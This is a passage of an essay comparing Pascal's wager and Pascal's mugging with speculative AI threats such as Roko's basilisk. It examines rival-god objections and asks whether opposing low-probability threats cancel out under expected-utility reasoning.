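# Pascal's wager and speculative AI threats: do opposing hypotheticals cancel out?

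## What do Pascal's wager and a speculative AI threat have in common?

In Pascal's wager, set out in his *Pensées*, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that He does, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Since 2007, philosophers have also debated a finite version, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a threat or promise so large that its tiny probability seems not to matter. Similar reasoning appears in discussions of artificial intelligence. In a speculative AI threat, someone claims, with little or no evidence, that an AI that might exist one day would cause vast harm unless people act in a certain way now, and that with so much at stake even a very small chance is reason enough to act.

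### Expected utility

These arguments all rely on a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the person choosing values it. To find the expected utility of an option, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

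The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives a simple example. A game with a fair coin costs a dollar to play. Heads pays three dollars, for a net gain of two, and tails pays nothing, for a net loss of one. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, playing is worth (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Not playing is worth 0, so the rule favours playing. If heads paid only two dollars, playing would also be worth 0, and it would make no difference whether one played.

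The rule works the same way when the odds are long. Suppose the coin is weighted so that heads comes up once in a thousand tosses. A prize of 3,000 dollars still makes the game worth playing, since (2,999 × 1/1,000) − (1 × 999/1,000) = 2, which is more than 0. Most people accept in ordinary life that higher stakes make up for a smaller chance, and fit smoke alarms against fires they will probably never have. This is harder to accept when the prize can grow without limit.

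### The wager

Pascal never finished the text, which survives as two sheets of paper full of corrections and afterthoughts. Commentators find at least three separate arguments in it, and the third is now called Pascal's wager.

He began from ignorance. "Reason can decide nothing here," Pascal wrote, and he compared the question to a coin landing at the far end of an infinite distance. Nor did he think that anyone could decline to bet, since a person who does nothing about God has in effect bet against Him. He first supposed that the chances were even. A gambler at even odds would be right to stake one life on winning three, so an eternity of happy life must be a far better bet. Then he saw that the even odds were unnecessary. In modern notation the choice looks like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values:

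| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. The two expected utilities are:

- Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite

The size of p doesn't matter as long as it is above zero, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. Someone who puts p at one in a billion gets the same infinite total on the first line as someone who puts it at one half. Anyone who accepts the table and the rule can escape the argument only by setting p at exactly zero, as a convinced atheist would. Some readers of Pascal think that the unbeliever's box should hold hell, at minus infinity, which makes the case stronger. Pascal advised people who cannot make themselves believe to act as believers do, taking holy water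 and having masses said, and to let belief follow.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of Pascal's argument. The best-known objection is that there could be rival gods who reward different bets. Other critics doubt that infinite utility means anything. Even if it does, the argument seems to support other choices just as well as betting on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Duff and Hájek with noticing that a person who tosses a coin, and bets on God only if it lands heads, also has an infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of a person who goes out for a hamburger instead, provided there is some chance that he will end up a believer anyway.

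Pascal's mugging uses finite stakes. It was designed to address the reasonable suspicion that Pascal's wager is a puzzle about infinity and can teach us little about small probabilities.

### The mugging of 2007

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. If the victim refuses, the stranger threatens to use magic powers from "outside the Matrix", the computer simulation in which the story supposes we live, to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

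The arrows are shorthand for repeated operations. With one arrow, 3^3 is 27. With two, 3^^3 is 3 raised to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and with three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The fourth arrow repeats the tower-building step roughly 3^^^3 times. The result is finite but too large for any physical comparison, since even 3^^^3 has far more digits than the known universe has atoms.

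Nobody believes the stranger, but a careful reasoner still has to decide how small a probability to give the threat. For this, Yudkowsky turned to the Solomonoff prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. The longer the shortest program that describes a hypothesis, the less probable that hypothesis is. The idea goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the measure of length with two numbers of a thousand digits each. The first consists entirely of 9s, so the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it, as does a one-line program. The second is random, and the only way to specify it is to write out all the digits. The first number is therefore simple and the second complex. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a hypothesis, its prior probability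 is 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes the prior more physically, as the probability that a computer produces a given output when each bit of its program is chosen by a coin flip. Short programs contribute most of this probability, because a particular sequence of ten flips is much more likely than a particular sequence of a thousand. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so in practice the prior is an ideal to approximate. It gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero, so anyone who reasons this way can't escape the wager as an atheist might, by giving God's existence a probability of zero.

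By this measure, the stranger's story rightly gets an extremely small probability, because describing it fully takes a long program. The description has to include an outer world, a computer there that can run simulations of any finite size, and a channel between its operator and the man asking for five dollars. The number of victims adds almost nothing to the length, because a very short program computes 3^^^^3, even though no computer could ever finish running it.

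Suppose the stranger first threatens 3^^^3 people and then adds an arrow, making it 3^^^^3. If we generously assume that the extra arrow adds ten bits of complexity, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write down. Yudkowsky's central point is that the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. In the coin game, by contrast, halving the chance of winning meant roughly doubling the prize to keep the game attractive. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

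An obvious fix is to penalize hypotheses for running time as well as length. Hutter describes such a measure, due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so under a prior built on that measure the probability of the threat would fall at least as fast as 1/N, and the stranger would gain nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky considered penalties on time and memory and called the idea "a hack that solves the problem", but worried that it might not be true. Real galaxies take far more computation than lights on a backdrop, so a reasoner who took the penalty seriously would have grounds to suspect that the night sky is only a backdrop, which seems too much to accept just to avoid handing over five dollars.

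Yudkowsky was less concerned about human victims than about AI. A person would decide that the mugger just wants money, and walk on. A machine built to maximise expected utility, using a workable approximation to the Solomonoff prior, would lack that common sense unless someone programmed it in. Unless the tiny probabilities on each side of the choice balanced exactly, the remaining difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh every other consideration, including the fate of the Earth. He had discussed a variant of the problem with three colleagues in 2006, and he published it without a solution. He added that he would sooner question his own understanding of rationality than pay the mugger.

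### The mugging of 2009

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a short dialogue and credited Yudkowsky with the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over tonight. Pascal refuses, even when the offer rises to ten times the contents. When pressed, he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver, and that he probably doesn't have that much money anyway.

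The mugger then changes his question. He says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and has magic that can produce any finite amount of utility. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will use it to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, which counts as one unit of utility. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. One ten-quadrillionth of that is 100, so after giving up the wallet Pascal stands to gain 99 units on average. He has already admitted that his utility function has no upper limit and that he is not averse to risk. When Pascal mentions doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that the offer is "strictly finite". Pascal sees no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

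This argument relies on a trick. Pascal names a single probability for every promise before he hears the promise, so the mugger can then pick a number large enough to outweigh it. Pascal might have kept his money if he had stuck to his earlier answer that belief should fall as the promise grows. The 2007 version is harder to dismiss on this point, at least for anyone who finds the Solomonoff prior attractive, because it allows belief to fall as the promise grows but gives a reason to think it will not fall fast enough.

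### The form they share

It makes little difference that one mugger threatens and the other promises. Expected utility compares options with each other, so losing something by refusing counts for as much as gaining it by complying. Let V be the size of what is at stake, let c be the cost of complying, and let p be the amount by which complying improves the chance of the better outcome. The rule then tells a person to comply whenever

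p × V > c.

For any cost and any fixed p above zero, some finite V is large enough to satisfy this inequality. In Bostrom's dialogue, the left side is 100 and the right side is 1. In the wager, V is infinite, so no calculation is needed. The term p is a difference between two probabilities, so if a stranger were going to kill all those people whether or not his victim paid, the victim would have no reason to pay, however certain the killing was.

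Each story has the same five parts, and a speculative AI threat has them too:

| | Pascal's wager | 2007 mugging | 2009 mugging | Speculative AI threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible agent | God | A stranger with powers from outside our simulation | A magician from the Seventh Dimension | An AI that someone may build one day |
| Demand | Live as a believer | Pay up | Hand over a wallet | Help to build it, for example |
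| Vast consequence | Infinite happiness | 3^^^^3 deaths | 1,000 quadrillion happy days | Suffering or death on an enormous scale |
| Probability | Anything above zero | Far too small to write out | One in 10 quadrillion | Tiny, with little or no evidence to fix it |
| Cost | Some worldly pleasures | Five dollars | Ten livres | Money, time, perhaps a career |

The comparison is slightly loose because Pascal did not think the probability that God exists was tiny, but his argument works just as well if it is.

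The argument about a future AI goes roughly as follows. People may one day build a system far more capable than they are. It might punish everyone who could have helped create it but didn't, perhaps by running and tormenting huge numbers of simulated copies of them. Hardly anyone would call this likely, but a modest donation toward building it costs little and the punishment would be immense, so donating has the higher expected utility. The best-known threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk, which a user of the web forum LessWrong posted in 2010.

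A speculative AI threat is somewhat less absurd than the mugger's in Pascal's mugging, because the AI would need a great deal of computing power rather than magic, and the stakes are still enormous. But the AI fits the mugger's role less well in another way. The mugger is there to state his terms, and he can argue, as Bostrom's mugger does, that his word must count for something. An AI that does not exist has stated no terms. Someone has guessed what it would want and presented that as its demand.

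Guesses of this kind are easy to invent. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan's (2023) sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger tells the reader that anyone can imagine the next person they meet making such an offer. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) treats Pascal's mugging as a problem about many hypotheses, each with a minuscule probability and extreme stakes. A claim needs both to belong in this group. If someone thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, that is an ordinary probability, whether or not the estimate is right. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager* reserves the word "Pascalian" for chances more like one in a sextillion.

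Such threats are easy to invent, which also suggests a way to answer them that a reader proposed in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. For every possible agent who would punish refusal, one can imagine another, no less likely on the evidence, who would inflict the same vast harm on those who comply. Does this counter-threat cancel the original, so that neither gives anyone a reason to act?

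## Why did rival gods trouble Pascal's wager?

According to the many-gods objection, Pascal's wager supports betting on countless rival gods equally well. The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager on these grounds in 1746, writing that "An Imam could reason just as well this way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A Muslim could put his own God into Pascal's table, keep the same numbers, and conclude that everyone should bet on Islam.

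### From real religions to invented gods

The rival god Diderot raised as an objection already had millions of worshippers, and later critics named others. The philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote in 1982 that the only church offering salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin.

Other critics proposed gods who would reward people for not believing. In the eighteenth century, David Hume suggested that a God who took offence at human folly would favour only philosophical sceptics, because they try to suspend judgment on matters so far beyond them. He was writing about religion in general, not the wager. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, follows the philosopher Jeff Jordan in crediting Leslie Stephen with first using such a god to argue against Pascal, in 1898.

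By the later twentieth century, critics no longer cared whether anyone had ever worshipped the gods they proposed. In 1966 James Cargile described one god for every real number x, each of whom likes contemplating x more than anything else. According to TheCollector's *Is It Rational to Believe in God?*, Paul Saka's examples include a Sidewalk god who rewards people for stepping on every third crack in the pavement, and a Cockroach god who wants them to worship insects. Saka's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the Professor's God. This god rewards people who humbly remain sceptical when they lack evidence, and punishes those who take up religion out of self-interest, as Pascal's argument invites them to do.

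*Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God* (Martin, 1983) describes the god closest to a modern counter-threat, a "Perverse Master" who inflicts infinite torment after death on anyone who believes in God or in any other supernatural being, including himself. He gives infinite bliss to people who believe in none. Martin assumed that because such a being is logically possible, the probability that he exists is above zero.

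The rival doesn't have to be a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest machines that give people supreme pleasure whatever they believe. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call this possibility "Atheism+".

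### How the sums go wrong

Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in ten of a god who saves only Christians, and one in a million of a god who saves only Muslims. All the other outcomes have finite values. The expected utilities are:

- Bet on Christianity: (1/10 × ∞) + a finite amount = ∞
- Bet on Islam: (1/1,000,000 × ∞) + a finite amount = ∞

The two bets have the same infinite expected value, although one is a hundred thousand times more likely to win. Because the reward is infinite, Pascal's argument works for any probability above zero, so it supports betting on any god who might offer such a reward.

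Unbelievers still lose by this calculation, since their expected utility is finite. Jordan and others have therefore given an "ecumenical" reply that the wager shows a person should bet on some god, though it may not show which one. An unbeliever might answer by adding a generous god who saves everyone, which would make the value of not believing infinite too. Duncan points out that this answer is weak because the unbeliever wins only if the generous god exists, while a Christian wins in that case and also if the Christian god exists, so belief still looks like the safer bet.

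A god who saves only unbelievers is a better answer to the ecumenical reply, because unbelief could then also lead to salvation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a sort of atheistic Buddhism in which only people who clear their minds of thoughts and desires attain nirvana, so someone preoccupied with believing in God would miss it.

So far every infinite value has been a reward. The Perverse Master also brings infinite punishments, as does a God who sends unbelievers to hell. In Martin's table, x, y and z are finite amounts:

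| | God exists (p₁) | Perverse Master exists (p₂) | Neither exists (p₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | +∞ | −∞ | −z |
| Believe in the Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | x |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | +∞ | y |

Believing in the Perverse Master is the worst choice, with an expected utility of minus infinity. The expected utility of believing in God is (p₁ × ∞) − (p₂ × ∞) − (p₃ × z). Martin let the two infinities cancel, which leaves only the finite loss from a mistaken belief. He did the same for believing in neither, which leaves a finite benefit. He concluded that a rational person has a practical reason to be an atheist.

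Martin is wrong to cancel the infinities, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. If it were 0, subtracting infinity from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0. His way of cancelling also ignores the probabilities, so a Perverse Master with one chance in a trillion of existing would exactly offset a God with one chance in two.

Without the cancelling, both believing in God and believing in neither have undefined expected utilities, so the rule can't rank them. Martin's table therefore blocks Pascal's conclusion without establishing Martin's own. Martin expected believers to respond by adding another god who makes belief favorable again, but he thought unbelievers could always add one more, so that everything would cancel in the long run. It is far from obvious that an endless list of such gods would cancel out.

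### Does any probability at all suffice?

Duncan calls a version of the many-gods objection ambitious if it claims that any probability above zero for a god who favours sceptics is enough to defeat the wager. Pascal reasons that God's probability doesn't matter so long as it is positive, and the ambitious version applies the same reasoning to the rival god.

Duncan thinks that the ambitious version fails, and he illustrates why with a choice between two free lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. SAFE BET pays if someone draws a black marble, and LONG SHOT pays if they draw the white one. When the prize is a million dollars, everyone should choose SAFE BET. Raising the prize to a trillion units of happiness only makes the choice clearer. If the prize is infinite, however, both tickets have infinite expected utility, so standard decision theory doesn't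 favour either. It would be absurd to conclude that the tickets are equally good. Any repair to the theory that makes SAFE BET the better choice will also make the probabilities of rival gods matter.

His own repair is to replace infinity with H, a finite number as large as one likes. Let p_c be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, and p_s the probability of a god who saves only sceptics. Let f be the net worldly advantage of not being a Christian, a finite number that combines all the smaller costs and benefits. Christian belief then has the higher expected utility exactly when

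p_c − p_s > f/H.

If f is 100 and H is 10^100, belief is the better bet as long as p_c exceeds p_s by more than 10^(−98). In practice, this means whenever p_c is larger than p_s. In one of Duncan's examples, the two probabilities are 0.00002 and 0.00001, and belief is by far the better bet even though almost certainly neither god exists.

The modest version of the objection is that nobody who needs the wager can show that p_c is larger. Duncan grants that scripture is evidence for the Christian god, but he considers it extremely weak, since the gospels contradict each other in places and their writers were not eyewitnesses. He also argues that a perfect god would not deny anyone salvation for an honest belief, just as a fair teacher would not give sweets to every pupil except the one with red hair. This counts against both gods, and Duncan gives each a probability of a small fraction of one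 per cent. It counts less against the god who favours sceptics, because that god at least rewards a kind of intellectual virtue, which is declining to believe without enough evidence.

Duncan does not think that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001 per cent in either direction. He concludes that the wager does not settle what to do. Christians may reasonably think that he gives scripture too little weight, and giving it even slightly more would restore the wager.

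Duncan's argument also gives no reason to remain an unbeliever. If the two probabilities were exactly equal, the terms containing H would drop out and the choice would depend on the worldly disadvantages. But if the probabilities are merely too close to compare, there may still be an undetected difference between them, which would outweigh every worldly disadvantage once multiplied by H. The argument therefore leaves a person without advice.

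### Can tradition or simplicity narrow the field?

Several defenders of Pascal would leave most of the rival gods out of the decision table. Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin argues that Pascal's audience, worldly Parisians around 1660, gave only Catholicism and atheism any probability above zero.

Saka disputes the history, noting that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism, the religions of the Americas and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. In *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001), he also rejects Jordan's test on epistemological and anthropological grounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders who want to limit the wager to "genuine options" never clearly define the term. If a genuine option is just one that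 people don't find bizarre, the test is hard to distinguish from prejudice.

Tradition may still be some evidence, since many people have claimed to have met the God of Abraham and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has claimed to have met the Sidewalk god. But that only makes the Sidewalk god less likely, and Pascal's argument depends on taking small probabilities seriously when the stakes are infinite. A defender who ignores the Sidewalk god as improbable has to explain why an atheist may not ignore Pascal's God for the same reason. Islam and Buddhism would also pass even a strict test of tradition.

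William Lycan and George Schlesinger proposed a different filter in 1989. Scientists often find that many theories fit the same observations, and they choose the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argued that an "absolutely perfect" God is the simplest kind, because perfection implies all the other qualities believers traditionally ascribe to him. A theory of a rival god leaves questions about his nature unanswered, and each answer makes the theory more complicated and therefore less probable.

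In *Betting on God* (1999), Armour-Garb argued that this strategy fails, although he thought defenders could overcome the many-gods problem another way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Jordan among those who hold that the wager at least leads to belief in some supreme being. The Professor's God and atheistic Buddhism are also problems for that conclusion.

Even if simplicity favours a perfect being, the wager also needs that being to reward only believers. Duncan argues that a perfect being would not do this. Oppy, in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, considers many gods who differ from the Christian one only in their moral qualities, and sees no reason to think this makes them less probable.

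### Can infinite rewards be compared?

Other replies keep all the rival gods in the wager but change how the decision rule handles infinity. Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. This gives the right answer about SAFE BET and LONG SHOT.

In his later paper *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Oppy objects that standard decision theory includes no such tie-breaker. An opponent of the wager could just as well take the ties as a sign that the theory should not handle infinite values at all. The objection has some force, but anyone who makes it still has to explain why SAFE BET is better.

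Jackson and Rogers offer a fuller method that also accounts for hell. They assume that nobody can feel infinitely happy at any moment, so an infinite reward must be a finite amount of happiness per day that goes on forever. To compare two religions, they calculate the expected totals over longer and longer periods and find the ratio the totals approach. If one heaven provides 1 unit a day and another provides 100, both totals grow without limit, but the ratio stays at 1 to 100.

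In their worked example, a fictional man called Peter chooses among eight simplified worldviews. The table shows his made-up figures for atheism and for the five worldviews with an endless afterlife. The pain is what people suffer if they pick a different worldview.

| Worldview | Peter's probability | Happiness per period | Pain per period | Long-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 50% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
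| Universalism (everyone is saved) | 20% | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Mormonism | 3% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Hinduism | 3% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Islam | 3% | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Christianity | 1% | 10 | 20 | 3 |

Atheism scores highest after one year because Peter thinks it the most likely. Its effects last only a century, though, so they stop mattering in the long run. Islam eventually scores highest because converting to it gains Peter its heaven and avoids its hell, an improvement of 30 units at a probability of 3 per cent. Converting to Christianity brings the same improvement at only 1 per cent, and Mormonism and Hinduism have milder hells. Universalism adds equally to every score because its god saves Peter whatever he chooses.

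With this method the ties disappear, and a perverse god matters only in proportion to his probability. Jackson and Rogers accept that a person who finds Atheism+ likely enough should remain an atheist, but they expect most people to find some religion more likely. The result therefore depends entirely on each person's probabilities, which the method does not supply.

Jackson and Rogers's argument also depends on a limit to how much anyone can feel at one moment. They admit that without this limit, a "super-worldview" could promise so much pleasure that it would outrank the others even if its probability were extremely low. Bostrom's mugger makes this kind of offer. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a similar worry that giving salvation a finite value might start a bidding war between sects. Duncan replies that the finite value H only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good,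 so no sect gains by naming a higher figure. This reply doesn't apply to a mugger, who gains from a higher figure because it is part of his threat or promise.

Jackson and Rogers also address the objection that the table ought to have infinitely many rows and columns. They reply that every decision involves endless possibilities, most of which people always have to leave out. This is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since the omitted possibilities would hardly change the total, but it is less convincing when each of them might bring an infinite reward.

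### Bartha's test of stability

*Infinity in Pascal's Wager* explains how the philosopher Paul Bartha avoids infinity by measuring every outcome against the best one. Salvation counts as 1 and every finite outcome counts as 0, so the value of a bet is the probability that it leads to salvation. If betting on God leads to salvation with probability p, that bet is worth p, and tossing a coin to decide whether to make it is worth p/2. The two options therefore differ in value, whereas they would be equal if both were worth infinity.

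On its own, this is another way of letting the probabilities decide. Bartha then adds a test for which probabilities a person may hold. The person calculates how well each bet does, raises the probability of any god whose bettors do better than average, lowers the others, and repeats. Probabilities are acceptable if this process leaves them unchanged and restores them after a small disturbance.

Suppose a jealous god, who rewards only those who bet on him, and a very nice god, who rewards everyone, each start with a probability of 1/2. Either god would reward a bet on the jealous god, so that bet is worth 1. Only the very nice god would reward a bet on the very nice god, so that bet is worth 1/2. The average, weighted by probability, is 3/4. The jealous god's new probability is 1/2 × 1 ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. After another round it is 6/7, and it keeps climbing towards 1.

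Bartha argues that a person should end up giving all their belief to jealous gods, such as Pascal's. His argument needs a stronger condition, that the probabilities also hold steady when someone introduces a new god. If he is right, perverse gods and generous gods no longer threaten the wager.

This result has a serious drawback. A perverse god who rewards none of his own bettors drops to zero probability after one round, even if he was by far the most likely god at the start. The nice god loses probability only because nobody needs to bet on him. Neither change is based on evidence that these gods exist. Anyone who thinks beliefs should follow evidence will see this as a reason to reject the test.

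The test also provides no independent reason to favour one jealous god over another. If the Christian god starts at 60 per cent and the Muslim god at 40, the figures are about 69 and 31 after one round and 84 and 16 after two. If the starting figures were reversed, the Muslim god would win. The procedure turns a small initial lead into certainty, so the result is justified only if there is a good reason for that lead.

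### Infinitesimal probabilities

Oppy instead questions the size of the probabilities. He points out that defenders of the wager often treat "above zero" and "finite" as the same thing, and so overlook infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

To show why rival gods matter, Oppy describes infinite families of possible gods. For every whole number n, there could be a god who rewards only people who live for exactly n years, another who rewards only the first n people to die, and a third who rewards everybody except those n people. Pascal said that reason can decide nothing about God. Someone who accepts this has no grounds for favouring any of these gods over the others, or over Pascal's. Oppy concludes that such a person should give each of them no more than an infinitesimal probability.

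The wager then stops working, because infinity times an infinitesimal can be enormous or trivial, depending on which infinity and which infinitesimal one chooses. Pascal seems to have allowed for this, since he claimed that his argument held when there was a finite number of chances of loss against the chance of gain. Oppy's list makes that number infinite.

A person can consider a long list of gods without giving any of them an infinitesimal probability. The first could get 1/4, the next 1/8, the next 1/16 and so on, and the total would never exceed 1/2. Oppy's conclusion also needs the premise that the evidence favours none of the gods. A Christian could try to answer the objection by giving infinitesimal probabilities only to the invented gods and an ordinary probability to his own. He would then need evidence for his own god, which Pascal's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

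### Believers and people facing a new threat

In *To Bet The Impossible Bet*, Harmon Holcomb complained that critics like Oppy construct gods whom nobody takes seriously. *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* replies that this complaint misunderstands the objection's purpose. Oppy accepts that theists may have good reason to prefer their God to one who rewards only people whose favourite number is 17. But Pascal was addressing people who do not believe, and they see about as much reason to believe in that god as in the theists' God.

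The replies that rely on tradition, simplicity or higher probability can therefore help someone who already has evidence for one god. He can consider every rival god and still find that his own religion is the best bet. But he also needs the wager less, since he has other reasons to believe.

Someone facing a newly invented threat is in a worse position, because the threat has no scripture, tradition or witnesses behind it. Simplicity does little to separate it from its opposite, since "punish those who refuse" and "punish those who comply" are equally short instructions. Schlesinger's tie-breaker and the method of Jackson and Rogers both depend on which possibility is more likely, so if the threat is even slightly more likely, following either one means giving in to it. Bartha's procedure would turn that slight difference into certainty.

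Oppy's infinitesimal probabilities would protect this person from a finite threat, since an infinitesimal multiplied by any finite harm is still infinitesimal. But a reasoner who uses the Solomonoff prior cannot assign them, because that prior gives every computable threat an ordinary positive probability.

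## Do opposing threats cancel when the stakes are finite?

Martin's cancelling failed because infinity minus infinity is undefined, but finite harms can be subtracted. If a threat and its counter-threat are equally large and equally probable, they cancel, and the decision depends only on what complying itself would require you to give up. The difficulty is how close to equal the two probabilities have to be.

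### How close the match must be

Suppose someone threatens a woman with a harm of size V, and complying would cost her c. Let p be the probability of the threat, on which the harm follows if she refuses, and q the probability of the counter-threat, on which the same harm follows if she complies. Refusing has an expected loss of pV, and complying has an expected loss of qV + c. Complying is better only if

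(p − q)V > c.

In the earlier formula, p × V > c, one letter stands for the whole difference. Duncan's condition for choosing between two gods has the same form, with his very large number H in place of V.

Suppose V is 10^15 units, c is 5 units and p is 10^(−10), or one in ten billion. Without a counter-threat, refusing has an expected loss of 100,000 units, so by the rule she should comply. If q is also exactly 10^(−10), the two threats cancel and she should keep her 5 units. But if q is 0.1 per cent smaller than p, the gap is 10^(−13), and multiplying it by 10^15 gives 100 units, twenty times c. The break-even gap is 5 ÷ 10^15, which is 0.005 per cent of p.

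| Gap between p and q, as a share of p | Expected harm avoided by complying | Net result of complying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 |
| 0.001% | 1 | −4 |
| 0.005% | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 100 | +95 |
| 1% | 1,000 | +995 |
| 0.1%, with q the larger | −100 | −105 |

So refusing is safe only if q is at least 99.995 per cent of p, and nobody can estimate how magicians behave that precisely.

The gap can still matter when she is unsure of its direction. Suppose she thinks that p and q differ by 0.1 per cent but isn't sure which is larger. If she considers both directions equally likely, the average gap is zero and she should refuse. If she leans 53 to 47 towards the threat, the average gap is 0.006 per cent of p, which is worth 6 units, so under the rule she should pay.

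The mugger can also shrink the margin by raising the stakes. If he makes the threat a thousand times larger and she finds it only ten times less believable, the break-even gap falls from 0.005 to 0.00005 per cent of p. (Whether belief ought to fall faster than that is a separate question about prior probabilities.)

With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, almost any difference between the opposing probabilities would matter, so Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that they would have to cancel exactly. Some readers thought they would. One gave the example of typing the letters QWERTYUIOP, which could cause countless deaths in some outer world but could just as easily prevent them, so nobody worries about it. Yudkowsky answered that these are different scenarios, and asked what would happen if an AI calculated both probabilities without wanting them to match.

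Under the Solomonoff prior, a threat and a counter-threat that sound equally simple in English could easily differ in probability. If the counter-threat's shortest program were one bit longer, the counter-threat would be half as probable as the threat. In the example above, that 50 per cent gap is ten thousand times the break-even figure.

Another reader complained that Yudkowsky was making up all the numbers while insisting that the difference between them had to favour paying. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference would be just as bad, because an AI that found the counter-threat very slightly more probable would go to any lengths to avoid paying, for an equally flimsy reason. So if the threats don't cancel, it doesn't follow that anyone should pay, since the tiny difference might favour refusing.

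### Many muggers in one alley

Hiller and Hasan offer the best defence of cancellation in their sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger points to the mugger's associates and says there could be many muggers in the alley. If Pascal declines, the Stranger argues, one of them might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has himself insisted that Pascal may not give any possible event a probability of zero.

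Hiller and Hasan call a possibility decision-theoretically salient once it has entered a person's calculation, either by itself or as part of a series to which the person has assigned probabilities. On their account, the mugger tricks Pascal by making a remote possibility salient on one side of the choice while its counterparts on the other side are left out of his calculation. Pascal counts the miracles that might happen if he pays but not those that might happen if he refuses.

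Pascal first suggests that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature should get the same minimum probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others, and a combination should be less likely than its parts. The Stranger instead pairs the outcomes. If Pascal gives up his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might grow wings and land in his own sink, which is equally likely as far as anyone can tell. If all the remote outcomes of paying and refusing can be paired this way, with equal probability and value, Pascal can ignore them and decide based on the ten livres.

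Cancelling opposing threats differs from ignoring small probabilities in general, which Hiller and Hasan consider irrational. Their Pascal still counts the slight risk that a drive in his car will worsen climate change, because the drive is more likely to do harm than good and no opposing possibility offsets that risk. The mugger then tries to divide an ordinary danger into moments, each with a negligible probability. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds and one quadrillionth, or in ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. But moving away makes each of these blows less likely, so no opposing possibility offsets them either, and Pascal steps back.

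The proposal explains why it seems foolish to pay without changing the rule of expected utility. It also explains why the offer is tempting, since people tend to weigh the possibility in front of them and forget the rest. But it works only if the two lists have equal totals, and the Stranger admits that if they didn't, Pascal might have to accept the offer. He also admits that some of the possibilities may be more likely than others. He says only that Pascal has no reason to favour one list over the other, but at these stakes even a very slight reason would be enough to decide whether Pascal should pay.

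### Does the mugger's word count for anything?

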